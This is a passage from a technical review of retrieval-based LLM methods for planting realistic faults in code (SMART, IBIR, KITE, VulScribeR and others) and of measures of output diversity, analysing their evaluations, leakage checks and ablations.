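Coupling rose in nine of the ten comparisons that involved a fine-tuned model. It fell slightly in both comparisons that involved GPT-4o, which had retrieval and chunking but no fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning caused the increase, which would be unsurprising after training on 13,760 coupled mutants, but a single model without fine-tuning is weak evidence.

The fine-tuned models' mutants also became easier to kill. With Qwen-2.5-32B on Defects4J, the share killed by any test rose from 66.5% to 76.0%. Among the killed mutants, the share killed by a bug-revealing test was 56% both before and after fine-tuning, assuming that the two published rates count the same mutants. So coupling may have risen only because more mutants broke something. That could still be useful if SMART produced fewer equivalent mutants, which don't change the program's behavior, but it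 is much weaker evidence that the faults had come to resemble the real bugs.

### Copies of the real bugs

A model that has seen a benchmark's bugs in training could score well by repeating them. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues excluded from the retrieval corpus every project that shares a name with one in the benchmarks, though this wouldn't catch code copied into a project with another name. They took the fine-tuning data from two Defects4J projects, Lang and Cli, and left both out of the evaluation. The training and evaluation data shared only 1.65% of two-token sequences and 0.019% of ten-token sequences.

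None of this controls for the models' original training data, so the team checked for leakage by counting mutants identical to the real bug. These made up between 1.91% (GPT-4o) and 2.59% (DeepSeek-Coder) of the output on Defects4J, and less than 0.3% on ConDefects. Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage had limited influence.

The percentages are less reassuring when converted to counts. They must be shares of mutants, because GPT-4o's 0.05% on ConDefects would be less than one bug if it were a share of bugs. On Defects4J, each model therefore produced roughly 280 to 570 copies for 701 bugs. Several copies may match the same bug, and a model can produce a simple bug without having memorized it. Still, ConDefects, whose creators built it partly to avoid leakage, had at most about 65 copies for 1,290 bugs.

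Copies can't account for much of the Ochiai average, because they are a small share of the mutants. They could matter more for detection, where a single copy is enough for a bug to count as detected. But LLMut used the same models, so memorization alone wouldn't explain SMART's advantage over it.

### Cost

Retrieval adds little time and few tokens. Building the index took about ten minutes, and searching it took 2.7 seconds per bug for whole methods or 6.5 seconds for chunks. Replacing LLMut's examples with retrieved ones lengthened the average query from 716 to 778 tokens.

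Chunking uses far more tokens. Wang and colleagues report that SMART uses 36.7% more tokens per query than LLMut, but it also makes 4.6 queries per method, compared with one for LLMut. SMART therefore uses about 4,500 tokens per method, more than six times as many as LLMut. Fine-tuning is a one-off step that takes about four hours for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 21 hours for the 32-billion-parameter one, which needed 140 GB of GPU memory.

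A tester could run LLMut's prompt six times and merge the results using the same number of tokens as SMART. This might produce usable results for many of the methods where a single call produced none, unless the model fails on the same methods every time. The evaluation doesn't include this baseline, so part of SMART's advantage may come from calling the model more often.

### What retrieval contributes

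To see what each component of SMART contributes, Wang and colleagues ran an ablation study comparing the full system with versions that had retrieval only, chunking only, retrieval with chunking, and chunking with fine-tuning. Retrieval alone brought substantial gains over LLMut. Chunking brought the largest gains, and adding retrieval to it helped little. The paper shows these results only as radar charts, without the underlying numbers, so readers can't tell exactly how much retrieval added to chunking, or whether retrieval improved coupling at all.

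The team suggests that chunking already gives the model enough context. I doubt this, because the prompt contains the whole method with or without chunking.

Chunking changes the number of calls and where the mutants go. If retrieval on its own helped mainly by getting more usable answers out of the model, chunking would make most of that help redundant.

It is also unclear which examples the chunking-only version had in its prompt. Its queries averaged 950 tokens, and adding retrieval raised the average to 979. Adding six examples would probably have taken more than 29 tokens, so the chunking-only version most likely already had a fixed set. If so, the ablation compares fixed with retrieved examples under otherwise equal conditions, and the difference was small.

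Even a large difference between LLMut and SMART would not show that similarity matters, because replacing LLMut's examples with SMART's changes three things at once: the examples come from real projects instead of QuixBugs, they vary from prompt to prompt, and they resemble the code being mutated. No version of SMART draws its six examples at random from the same 130,000 bugs. Random examples would still come from real projects and vary between prompts, but they would not be chosen for their resemblance to the code. If they worked as well as retrieved ones, a tester could do without the encoder and the search.

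The closest thing to such a test is a comparison of three similarity measures on 100 bugs. Euclidean distance and the dot product each led to 85 detected bugs, and cosine similarity led to 81. Wang and colleagues chose Euclidean distance, which also had the best average Ochiai coefficient (0.20, against 0.19 and 0.18), although cosine similarity produced more mutants that compiled. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. All three measures also select similar code, so they may often retrieve the same bugs, and the comparison can't show how much worse dissimilar bugs would be.

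## What to store and how to match it to new code

SMART stores each old bug as a pair of code snippets and retrieves the pairs whose code is closest to the new code. Even if that kind of similarity doesn't matter, another kind might. Two methods can share most of their vocabulary without being prone to the same mistake, and the same mistake can occur in programs that do quite different things. The contents of the stored record largely determine what a search program can compare, and other systems store quite different records.

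### Bug reports and descriptions

*IBIR* starts from a bug report written in ordinary language. It ranks the project's files by comparing the report's words with those in the files, including method names, documentation and developers' notes on past changes. It then ranks the individual statements in the top 20 files and applies an automatic repair tool's patterns in reverse to each one. For example, if a repair pattern adds a missing statement, the reversed pattern deletes one.

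For one bug report about Commons Math, a Java mathematics library, the top-ranked line was a `return` statement that calls `getPct`. The first fault that IBIR planted there replaced `getPct` with `getCumPct`. A programmer had confused the same two methods in one of the bugs that Just and colleagues examined. IBIR can try several similar methods because it first uses the bug report to narrow the search to a few lines.

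IBIR's evaluation used 280 real bugs from Defects4J and a stricter definition of coupling than SMART's. A planted fault counted as coupled to a bug only if it broke at least one test that reveals the bug and no other tests. With 100 faults per bug, IBIR produced at least one coupled fault for about 36% of the bugs, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen rule-based mutants. About 5% of IBIR's individual faults were coupled.

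Much of this advantage came from placing mutants closer to the bug. The random mutants were spread over the whole project, so most were far from it. When both methods mutated only the class (usually one file) that the developers had fixed, the random mutants' average Ochiai coefficient rose from 0.010 to 0.066, and IBIR's rose from 0.163 to 0.217. IBIR's average was then about three times as high as the random mutants', down from about sixteen times.

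None of this tests whether an old bug can suggest faults for new code, because IBIR puts the reported bug back into the corrected version of the same project. A word like `getPct` links the report to the right line in that project, but it would rarely appear in another one. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes another single-project method, in which a model adds bugs by selectively undoing old fixes from the project's history. A young project has few such fixes, which limits the bugs the model can add this way.

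A description written for reuse might transfer better to new code. *PyResBugs* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and Liguori, 2025) contains 5,007 Python bugs that escaped testing and surfaced after release. Each entry has the faulty and the fixed code, plus three handwritten descriptions of how to plant the fault. For a bug in a queue's `put` method, the most detailed description says to remove the `try` block and the variable `release_fsema`. A vaguer one mentions a change to the release mechanism that could cause a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. The vaguest gives only a category, "wrong algorithm small sparse modifications".

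The detailed description is too specific to use for a different program, where the variable doesn't exist. The category is almost no help. The deadlock description could be adapted, but it doesn't include what sort of code it would suit.

The dataset paper includes no experiment on generating faults. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) later fine-tuned two models on the code pairs alone and compared them with ProFIPy, a rule-based tool, on the cloud platform OpenStack. On 37 functions that all three altered, one model's faults caused observable failures in 18 cases, the other's in 22, and ProFIPy's in 19.

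The types of failure differed more. Twenty of those functions belonged to the service that runs virtual machines. In that service, one model's faults caused a crash at start-up in six cases and the other's in five, compared with one for ProFIPy. ProFIPy's faults more often caused silent failures, in which the system reported success but the result was unusable. The start-up crashes are odd, because the models were trained on bugs that had escaped testing, and testing should catch a service that doesn't start. The numbers are small, but they fit the warning from De Rosa and colleagues that a plausible change to the code "is not necessarily a realistic fault". It is still unknown whether the written descriptions would have helped.

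### Whole vulnerable functions

In *VulScribeR*, Daneshvar, Nong and colleagues (2024) stored whole C and C++ functions with known security vulnerabilities. They wanted more data to train vulnerability detectors, so they judged the generated code mainly by how well a detector learned from it.

One of their prompts, Injection, contains a clean function, a similar vulnerable one with the vulnerable lines marked, and instructions to work the vulnerable function's logic into the clean one. Another, Extension, does the reverse, adding parts of the clean function to the vulnerable one. Retrieved code therefore ends up in the output, whereas SMART uses it only as an example for the model to imitate. Neither prompt mentions vulnerabilities, because the team wanted the model to focus on merging two pieces of code.

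The search uses BM25, a standard formula that scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. BM25 alone could keep returning similar vulnerable functions, so the team first divided the functions into five clusters by their embeddings and took the best matches from each cluster in turn.

Daneshvar and colleagues also ran a control that SMART's evaluation lacks, in which they paired clean and vulnerable functions at random. They added 5,000 generated functions to the training data of three detectors and tested each detector on two datasets. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerabilities found. They are simple averages of the published results, taken over both LLMs where one was used.

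| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Original data only | 14.0 |
| Plus duplicates of existing vulnerable functions | 15.5 |
| Plus Injection, random pairs | 16.8 |
| Plus Injection, retrieved pairs | 17.6 |
| Plus Extension, random pairs | 15.9 |
| Plus Extension, retrieved pairs | 17.4 |

Retrieved pairs beat random ones in 9 of 12 settings for Injection and in 11 of 12 for Extension. Retrieval accounts for about a third of Injection's improvement over the row with duplicates, and about three-quarters of Extension's.

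Similarity did help here, though all the scores are low and the differences small. When a model merges two unrelated functions, the join is likely to show, and Daneshvar and colleagues themselves worry that injected code with little connection to its surroundings "gives itself away". Similar functions are easier to merge smoothly. This advantage may not apply to SMART, because a one-line edit of the kind it makes doesn't merge two functions.

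The retrieved and random conditions also differed in their clean functions, not just in the pairing, because the retrieval step scores every clean function and keeps only the best-matched pairs. In addition, a detector can learn from code that isn't realistic, or even vulnerable. When the team inspected 50 samples from each prompt, 82% of the Injection samples and 90% of the Extension samples were vulnerable. The models were GPT-3.5 and a small version of CodeQwen1.5, both long outdated.

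*AVIATOR* (Lbath, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that retrieves pairs of clean and vulnerable code with the changed lines marked, much like SMART's pairs. Before the model edits the new function, a separate step lists the safeguards that keep the intended vulnerability out, such as an input length check, so that the model can remove or weaken one of them. This step checks whether the new function contains anything for the fault to break, which is more useful than checking whether two functions look alike.

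AVIATOR planted the intended vulnerability in 91–95% of cases, and detectors trained on its output scored about 3% higher on average than those trained on VulScribeR's. The study's research questions cover fine-tuning and how the workflow is arranged, but not the effect of retrieval alone.

### Bug mechanisms

In *Knowledge-Guided Synthetic Bug Feedback for LLM-Based Unit Test Generation*, Wang, Li and Zhi (2026) put the conditions that a fault needs into the stored record. Their system, KITE, plants faults in a Java method and has an LLM write tests that catch them, in the hope that those tests will also catch real bugs.

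KITE's records describe bug mechanisms. Each one states what goes wrong, where that could happen and how to reproduce it in another method. For the chart legend that counted columns instead of rows, a record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Possible content |
|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The code measures a table along the wrong dimension |
| Where it applies | Code that can ask for either of two similar counts |
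| How to reproduce it | Replace the call for one count with the call for the other |

Nothing in this record mentions charts or legends. It would apply equally well to a spreadsheet or a chessboard.

Wang, Li and Zhi built the library from 2,069 bug records in five Java collections, leaving out every project used in their evaluation. KITE compares the faulty and corrected code using abstract syntax trees, which represent a program by its grammatical structure, and generates the three summaries from the part that changed. It then groups bugs with similar summaries, and a review removes groups that are unclear or unlikely to transfer. This left 1,325 mechanisms, so many must rest on only one or two bugs. A mechanism is therefore often closer to a careful summary of one bug than to a general rule about programming.

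### Matching by meaning and by structure

KITE searches this library in two ways. For the semantic search, it writes a similar three-part summary of the new method, describing what behaviour could go wrong, under what local conditions, and which edits could cause it. An embedding model then finds the mechanisms with the closest summaries.

For its structural search, KITE records the main statements and expressions in the code, such as conditions, method calls, assignments and returns, and how they are connected. It leaves out variable names and literal values, so the search ignores what the code is about. For example, `response.write(url)` and `out.append(text)` are recorded in much the same way, because each calls a method on an object and passes it a value.

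If an old fragment and a new one have identical structures, KITE treats this as a strong match. Otherwise it measures how much they overlap, mainly with a version of the Jaccard index that counts repeated items:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{\sum_x \min(a_x,b_x)}{\sum_x \max(a_x,b_x)},$$

where $a_x$ and $b_x$ are the numbers of times item $x$ occurs in each fragment. Suppose one fragment has a condition, two calls and a return, and the other has a condition, one call and two returns. The smaller counts add up to 3 and the larger ones to 5, so the overlap is 0.6. (KITE also counts the connections between items, which this example leaves out.)

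Each structural match leads back to the mechanism the old fragment came from. KITE ranks a mechanism higher if both searches find it, but keeps those that only one finds. SMART's encoder, by contrast, compresses the code's vocabulary and structure into a single vector, so a strong mismatch in one can cancel a good match in the other.

### Planting the fault

KITE gives the LLM the chosen mechanism and information about the surrounding project, including the types the method uses, the code it depends on and any related tests. The model returns a plan containing the mechanism's name, the predicted change in behaviour, and a small edit written as code before and after. An ordinary program then finds the right place in the file and makes the edit.

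The fault has to pass four checks before KITE uses it:

- the edit stays inside the method;
- the code compiles;
- the edit uses only constructs that work in that project;
- a test could tell the faulty version from the correct one.

The last check is meant to catch equivalent mutants. Of 1,225 plans, 1,201 eventually led to an accepted fault, about seven per method on average.

KITE then takes the faults one at a time. If the current tests miss a fault, KITE shows the LLM what the tests did on the correct and faulty versions and gives it up to five rounds to improve the tests. A new set of tests replaces the old one only if it passes on the correct code, catches the current fault and still catches every fault the old set caught.

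### Results on 172 real bugs

Wang, Li and Zhi evaluated KITE and competing LLM systems on 172 bugs from five Defects4J projects, each with a fix that could be traced to a single method. They gave the systems, which all used GPT-5.4, only the corrected code, then ran the generated tests on the buggy version. Their real-bug detection rate is the share of bugs that these tests expose, so it can't be compared with SMART's figure of the same name.

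KITE detected 72.67% of the bugs. The best competitor, MutGen, which shows the LLM ordinary mutants that its tests have failed to kill, detected 52.33%. Asking GPT-5.4 for tests in a single step, with no feedback, detected 23.26%. The team also removed parts of KITE one at a time:

| System | Bugs detected | Real-bug detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| KITE | 125 | 72.67% |
| without project information | 121 | 70.35% |
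| without semantic matching | 118 | 68.60% |
| without structural matching | 118 | 68.60% |
| without planted faults as feedback | 91 | 52.91% |
| MutGen | 90 | 52.33% |

Without the planted faults, KITE did about as well as MutGen, so the faults account for nearly all of its lead. KITE also used more tokens than MutGen, about 177,000 per method against 105,000 on the methods that every system could handle, but this extra computation is a less likely explanation. Removing the feedback reduced KITE's token use by only a tenth, from 225,000 to 202,000 over the ablation runs, but lowered its detection rate by 19.76 points.

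MutGen's tests also killed slightly more ordinary mutants than KITE's (55% against 53%) but found 35 fewer real bugs. KITE's faults were apparently better targets for the tests than ordinary mutants, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

Removing either kind of matching lowered performance by 4.07 points, or seven bugs. The team reports one result for each version, and an LLM's answers vary, so this difference could be partly due to chance. It is also a poor measure of what matching contributes overall, because when one search was removed, the other still selected mechanisms.

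Individual bugs give better evidence that the two searches find different things. KITE detected 19 bugs that every other system missed, 16 of them only after it had improved its tests against planted faults. Both searches found the crucial mechanism in five of those 16 cases, only the structural search found it in another five, and only the semantic search found it in the remaining six.

### A URL bug in a CSV library

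One of the five structural cases is Csv:14, a bug in Apache Commons CSV. The library writes tables as text files with commas between the fields, and a field may need quotation marks if it contains something like a line break. In minimal mode, the library should add quotation marks only when necessary. But the rule for the first character of a field had a bug, so the library put quotation marks around a field consisting of a single backslash, which didn't need them.

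The mechanism that KITE ranked first for this method came from a bug in how another program escaped ampersands in web addresses. Its semantic score was zero. Two embeddings rarely have a similarity of exactly zero, so the semantic search probably didn't return it. The structural search matched it in three places. The old code contained `response.write(url)`, which writes a value to an output, and the CSV method did the same with `out.append(...)`.

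The LLM didn't plant the fault at that call. It looked for a place where the CSV method could over-treat a harmless character, and found a loop that checks for characters requiring quotation marks. In simplified form, the planted fault changed

```java
if (c == LF || c == CR) { quote = true; }
```

to

```java
if (c == LF || c == CR || c == '\\') { quote = true; }
```

where `LF` and `CR` are the line-break characters. To catch this fault, the LLM wrote a test that a lone backslash stays unquoted. The test passed on the correct code and failed on the planted fault. It also failed on the real buggy version, although the real bug was in a different part of the method.

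A search by subject would have favoured old bugs in CSV libraries, or at least in code about tables, and would have been unlikely to find one involving web addresses. Yet the two bugs involve the same kind of mistake, since in both a program mishandles a special character on its way to the output. KITE's most common mechanisms also apply across subjects. One of them, "Drop Global Ajax Guard", removes a check designed for a type of web request, but KITE used it 17 times in libraries for command lines, compression, CSV, JSON and HTML. The missing check was presumably the useful part of the record in those cases.

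Meaning may still matter. A programmer would probably say that the URL bug and the CSV bug both involve escaping, which is a similarity in meaning. KITE's summaries or its embedding model didn't capture this connection, but a better semantic search might have found it. The structural match was also a rather weak clue, because a huge number of methods write a value to an output. It gave the LLM the right mechanism, and the LLM inferred what over-escaping would mean in a CSV file.

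The choice of a backslash may also have been partly luck. The same mechanism would have justified adding dozens of other harmless characters to the condition, and most of them would not have led to a test containing a backslash. A backslash is an obvious character to test in code that handles escaping, so GPT-5.4 could have chosen it by itself. It could also have memorized the bug, which has been public for years. KITE's library excluded Commons CSV, but GPT-5.4's training data may not have. The competing systems used the same model and missed the bug, so memorization alone wasn't enough to find it.

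### What KITE leaves open

KITE's results don't show whether it needs to choose its mechanisms carefully. The evaluation has no version that keeps the planted faults but draws mechanisms at random from the library, and none that uses the same few mechanisms for every method. Either could do well. One mechanism, which removes a check that stops the program after a failure, supplied 99 of the 1,201 planted faults, so a short fixed list of such mechanisms might suit many methods.

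The high acceptance rate, with 98% of plans leading to a usable fault, is ambiguous for the same reason. The searches may be very good at finding mechanisms that fit, or GPT-5.4 may be good at making almost any mechanism fit, and the CSV case shows some of both. Giving the model randomly chosen mechanisms would separate the two explanations, and asking it for a plausible fault without the library would show whether the library is needed. Putting MutGen's ordinary mutants through KITE's procedure would also help, because both kinds of fault would then have the same project information and number of rounds.

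The realism of the faults is also uncertain, because the evaluation mostly measures the tests. Wang, Li and Zhi report that the final tests caught 983 of the planted faults, but that number depends on both the quality of the tests and how easy the faults were to catch. They give no coupling rate or Ochiai coefficient. Both would be easy to calculate, since Defects4J supplies the bug-revealing tests and KITE has already produced the faulty methods.

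The evidence that these faults are realistic is so far indirect. Tests that the LLM had improved by trying to detect the faults exposed 34 more real bugs than tests written without them. Some of the faults may have behaved like the real bugs, as the backslash fault did for at least one input. Others may have helped only by leading the LLM to test a part of the method that its tests had missed, which even an unrealistic fault can do.

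## How retrieval affects the diversity of what is generated

A tester who already has one mutant that counts columns instead of rows gains little from nine more with the same mistake. Mutants can differ only in wording or in what goes wrong, and their diversity also depends on which mutants are compared. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) distinguishes per-input diversity, the variety among several outputs for the same input, from across-input diversity, the variety among the outputs for all inputs together. A tool that plants the same ten mistakes in every method has high per-input diversity and low across-input diversity. That may suit a developer testing one method, but not a researcher who wants a large and varied collection of faults.

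### Wording and kind of failure

Self-BLEU measures how much the outputs repeat each other's wording. It compares each output with the others using BLEU, the score based on shared runs of tokens, and averages the results, so a high value means low diversity. It tends to rise with the size of the set because common phrases recur more often. In one test from *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026), it rose from about 0.1 to 0.3 as the sample grew, so scores are comparable only between sets of equal size.

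Mean pairwise embedding distance is an attempt to measure differences in meaning. An encoder turns the $n$ outputs into vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and the measure averages the cosine distance over all pairs:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr).$$

If three outputs have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and the mean is 0.4.

Another way to measure diversity is to count the kinds of output directly. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's outputs into classes and uses the number of classes as the score. Two outputs belong to the same class if a user who has seen one would gain nothing from the other. A classifier does the sorting, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs. A tester could instead put two mutants in the same class if they fail exactly the same tests. This needs no judgement, but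 a coarse test suite would put different faults in the same class.

These measures can disagree badly. Here are two imaginary sets of mutants for the chart legend, all of which replace `dataset.getRowCount()`. The rough wording score, a single-token version of self-BLEU, is the average share of a mutant's names, numbers and operators that also appear in other mutants in its set.

| | Counting the columns | Miscounting the rows |
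|---|---|---|
| Mutant 1 | `dataset.getColumnCount()` | `dataset.getRowCount() - 1` |
| Mutant 2 | `dataset.getColumnKeys().size()` | `dataset.getRowCount() + 1` |
| Mutant 3 | `dataset.getColumnKeys().toArray().length` | `-dataset.getRowCount()` |
| Repeated wording | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Kinds of failure | 1 | 3 |

The mutants on the left all do the same thing. Those on the right do different things, such as dropping the last product, looking for a product that doesn't exist, or leaving the legend empty. Yet the left-hand set scores as much more varied in wording. A model could write ten ways of counting the columns, and they would still be only one kind of mutant. The non-duplicate rate that Wang and colleagues report (95.62% for SMART, 87.38% for LLMut) wouldn't reveal this problem either, since it excludes only identical text.

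Embeddings do not reliably measure diversity. Zhang and colleagues tested several existing similarity scores, including one based on embeddings, and found that they diverged from human judgement. Counting classes can also mislead, because nonsensical answers can fall into many different classes. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, gave the most distinct answers in their tests, 6.74 out of ten. But it got only 2.81 on a score that also takes quality into account, while Gemma-2-2B got 4.63 with fewer distinct answers. For mutants, it makes sense to count classes only among the valid ones.

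### Spreading and narrowing

Language models tend to repeat themselves when writing code. *DivAlgo* (2026) compares 50 solutions per programming problem from each model with solutions by people. It measures diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of different items in a set. Human solutions scored 14.27, while those from the best model, Gemini-flash-3.8, scored 4.84.

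Retrieval could make the generated faults more diverse because different inputs bring different examples into the prompt. A date parser and a chart legend should retrieve different bugs, so the faults the model generates for them should differ too. But the six bugs nearest to one piece of code are likely to be near each other, which could make the faults for that code more alike. LLMut's fixed examples don't have this problem because the team picked them to differ from each other.

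Retrieval can make the whole collection of mutants far more varied while making each method's mutants less varied. Suppose a model copies only the kinds of mistake in its prompt, and a tester runs it on 100 methods. If every prompt contains LLMut's six examples, each method gets the same six kinds of fault, so the collection also has six. If each method instead retrieves six bugs of only two kinds, and no two methods retrieve the same kind, each method gets two kinds and the collection has 200. Both effects would be weaker in practice, because real models copy their prompts less literally and real bugs recur.

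*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of retrieval narrowing the results. One question needed two Wikipedia articles, "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". The five nearest neighbours were the Birthday Honours articles for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927, so the search missed "George V".

This may affect SMART less than the example suggests, because SMART matches code rather than mistakes, and six similar pieces of code can contain six different mistakes. They can also all contain the same one, and the SMART evaluation doesn't report how often that happens. Library size also matters. KITE's library is much smaller than SMART's corpus, and KITE often gives different methods the same mechanism.

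### Retrieved documents and fixed prompts

*SynthesizRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024), an older experiment outside software, compared retrieval with a fixed prompt and measured diversity directly. It used Llama-2 Chat 13B to write training data for text classifiers, such as news articles and product reviews. The baseline sent the model the same prompt thousands of times, and in the main version that prompt included 32 worked examples. SynthesizRR used each of a small set of real texts as a search query, retrieved dozens of documents for it, and had the model rewrite each document into a new text of the required class.

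The text SynthesizRR generated with retrieval had much more varied wording than the fixed prompt's output, with self-BLEU close to that of human writing. It also mentioned a much wider range of things. Among 8,000 product reviews, the fixed prompt produced the names of 480 different organisations, compared with 2,718 for SynthesizRR and 3,943 for real reviewers. Adding worked examples to SynthesizRR's prompts, including examples built from retrieved documents, made the wording more varied for news but not for products.

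Much of the variety came from the documents. For example, a review based on a description of a laptop microphone will mention the microphone. Each prompt also had its own document to rewrite, so having similar documents for one query did little to reduce variety. SMART instead puts six retrieved bugs into one prompt as examples to imitate, so its output could be less varied and copy less directly from the retrieved bugs.

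Divekar and Durrett also replaced the retrieved documents with random ones from the same collection for two tasks, sorting news by topic and detecting political bias. In the table, entity entropy is higher when the generated texts spread their mentions over more people, places and organisations. Accuracy is that of a classifier trained on those texts.

| Task | Documents | Self-BLEU | Entity entropy | Accuracy |
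|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | retrieved | 0.23 | 6.72 | 85.4% |
| | random | 0.22 | 7.07 | 35.6% |
| Political bias | retrieved | 0.35 | 6.11 | 78.8% |
| | random | 0.25 | 7.40 | 78.8% |

Random documents gave texts at least as diverse as similar documents did, so the variety came from changing the document each time. Similarity affected whether the texts were useful in only one task, writing about a given topic. A model can't easily turn a random article into one about a given topic, but it can put a political slant on almost any article. The need for similar code may also depend on the type of fault. A model can remove a check from nearly any method that has one, but a fault that confuses rows with columns needs code with two similar counts.

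Changing the worked examples at random doesn't guarantee more varied outputs. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o prompts that kept the same three examples with prompts that drew new ones for every call. The mean pairwise cosine similarity of the outputs, which is lower when they are more diverse, fell from 0.574 to 0.511 for emails but rose from 0.427 to 0.463 for school maths problems.

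### Similar, varied and random examples

If similar examples narrow the output, a tester could choose varied examples instead. Lopez, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried this with chest radiology reports in *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation*. They embedded 5,000 real reports, grouped them into 50 clusters, and took the central report from each. In each prompt, they gave Llama-3.1 8B five of these 50 reports and asked it for a new one. For comparison, they repeated this with 50 random reports and with no examples.

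The team trained classifiers to recognise five conditions from the generated reports. AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive report above a random negative one, was 0.94 with varied examples, 0.88 with random examples and 0.90 with no examples. With extra real reports, it was 0.98. Each classifier also trained on 50 real reports, and when the prompts used varied or random examples, these were the same 50 that supplied the prompts. Some of the gain from varied examples may therefore come from better real reports rather than better generated ones. The study also doesn't measure how varied the generated reports were.

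Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, compared similar, varied and random examples directly, though they measured the accuracy of the answers and not their diversity. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B with four examples in the prompt:

| Examples | Sentiment of film reviews | Maths problems | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
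| Random | 91.3 | 82.2 | 12.5 |
| Most similar | 94.1 | 82.0 | 62.8 |
| Most similar within a varied subset | 91.5 | 82.1 | 33.8 |
| Balance of similarity and variety | 92.8 | 81.7 | 71.1 |

The choice of examples made a large difference for database queries but hardly any for maths. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to what the model already knew. It could do the maths without much help, but it had to learn from the examples how to query that particular database. Planting a bug in ordinary Java is probably closer to the maths case, since current models have seen many Java bugs. That would be consistent with the small benefit of adding retrieval to SMART's chunking. Planting a bug in code that uses an unfamiliar in-house library might be closer to the database case.

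Results on neighbouring tasks are similarly mixed. *Automated Test Suite Enhancement Using Large Language Models with Few-shot Prompting* (2026) found that when generating unit tests, examples that matched both the problem and the source code gave consistently high code coverage, but rule-based selection did about as well as random choice. *Use Random Selection for Now* (2024) recommends choosing examples at random when generating extra training text. Random examples or none usually worked best when the test data resembled the training data, and deliberately dissimilar examples helped slightly in some cases when it didn't.

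### Maximal marginal relevance

In 1998 Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a simple way to balance similarity and variety, which they called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It picks examples one at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling those already picked. *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (2022) applies it to the examples in a prompt. For a new input $x$, a candidate $u$ and the set $S$ of examples chosen so far, the score is

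$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(x,u)-(1-\alpha)\max_{s\in S}\mathrm{sim}(u,s).$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the penalty disappears and MMR becomes ordinary nearest-neighbour search.

Suppose the new code is the chart legend, and the prompt has room for two of these three invented bugs:

| Candidate | Similarity to the new code | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|
| A: rows and columns swapped | 0.90 | – |
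| B: rows and columns swapped in another chart | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| C: missing check for an empty table | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Nothing has been picked yet, so A wins the first place on similarity alone. With $\alpha=0.5$, the scores for the second place are

$$B:\ 0.5\times0.88-0.5\times0.95=-0.035,$$
$$C:\ 0.5\times0.70-0.5\times0.30=0.20.$$

MMR selects C, so the prompt now contains two kinds of mistake. Nearest-neighbour search would have selected B. MMR would also select B if $\alpha$ were above about 0.78, because the penalty would then be too small to outweigh B's greater similarity to the new code.

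Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, tested MMR on four classification tasks. It did better than similarity alone in 15 of 24 settings, tied in two and did worse in seven, mostly by small margins. Brouillette and colleagues offer an explanation for such uneven results. When they retrieved documents for question answering, adding variety helped if near-duplicates crowded out documents that the question needed. If the collection had few near-duplicates, adding variety did harm by replacing relevant documents with less relevant ones. They therefore recommend diversifying only when the nearest results contain fewer distinct documents than the task requires.

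A tester could adapt this rule by asking how many different faults a piece of code should get. Near-duplicates are hard to recognise, though. Two missing checks in unrelated programs may have very different code, so a code encoder would treat them as different even though they teach the model the same mistake. One option is for the formula to measure relevance by comparing code, and repetition by comparing descriptions of the mistake, like those in KITE's library.

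### Turning varied examples into varied faults

Even a well-chosen mix of examples may not be enough to make the output diverse. Hu and colleagues found that retrieving more diverse documents did not by itself make a model's answers to open-ended questions more diverse, because the model kept giving the same few views. Their system, DIVERGE, lists the views it has already covered, asks the model for one not on the list, and retrieves documents to support it. This roughly doubled diversity compared with asking the model directly, with little loss of quality. A fault generator could likewise list the kinds of mistake it has already planted in a method and ask for a different kind.

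Simpler prompts can provide some of this diversity without a corpus. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for several emails in one reply, the mean similarity fell to 0.363, a much larger drop than new examples had produced. In *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025) found that asking for 20 software requirements at a time reduced similarity by 22–28% compared with asking for one. LLMut and SMART already request several mutants per call, so they may have this benefit with or without retrieval.

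Few studies count kinds of failure, but *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) does so for tests of two web applications. It uses the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the sets of failure modes that the tests triggered. Using different prompts with one model produced about half as much overlap as using different models with the same prompt, which suggests that prompts can change which failures occur and not just how the tests are worded. However, low overlap doesn't guarantee good coverage. With one rigid prompt, every model triggered the same seven failure modes in one application, so the overlap was complete. Two models that each triggered a single, different mode would have no overlap but would cover only two modes.

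Optimising for any of these measures is also risky. El-Hajjami and Salinesi had a program rewrite its own prompts to maximise embedding distance. The wording became more varied, but classifiers trained on the results improved on some tasks and got worse on others. A fault generator tuned only for distance could produce elaborate variations on a single fault, such as different ways of counting the columns. The reverse problem occurs in automated red-teaming, where a program that aims only for successful attacks tends to repeat the same one.

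## Generating new test inputs from earlier failures

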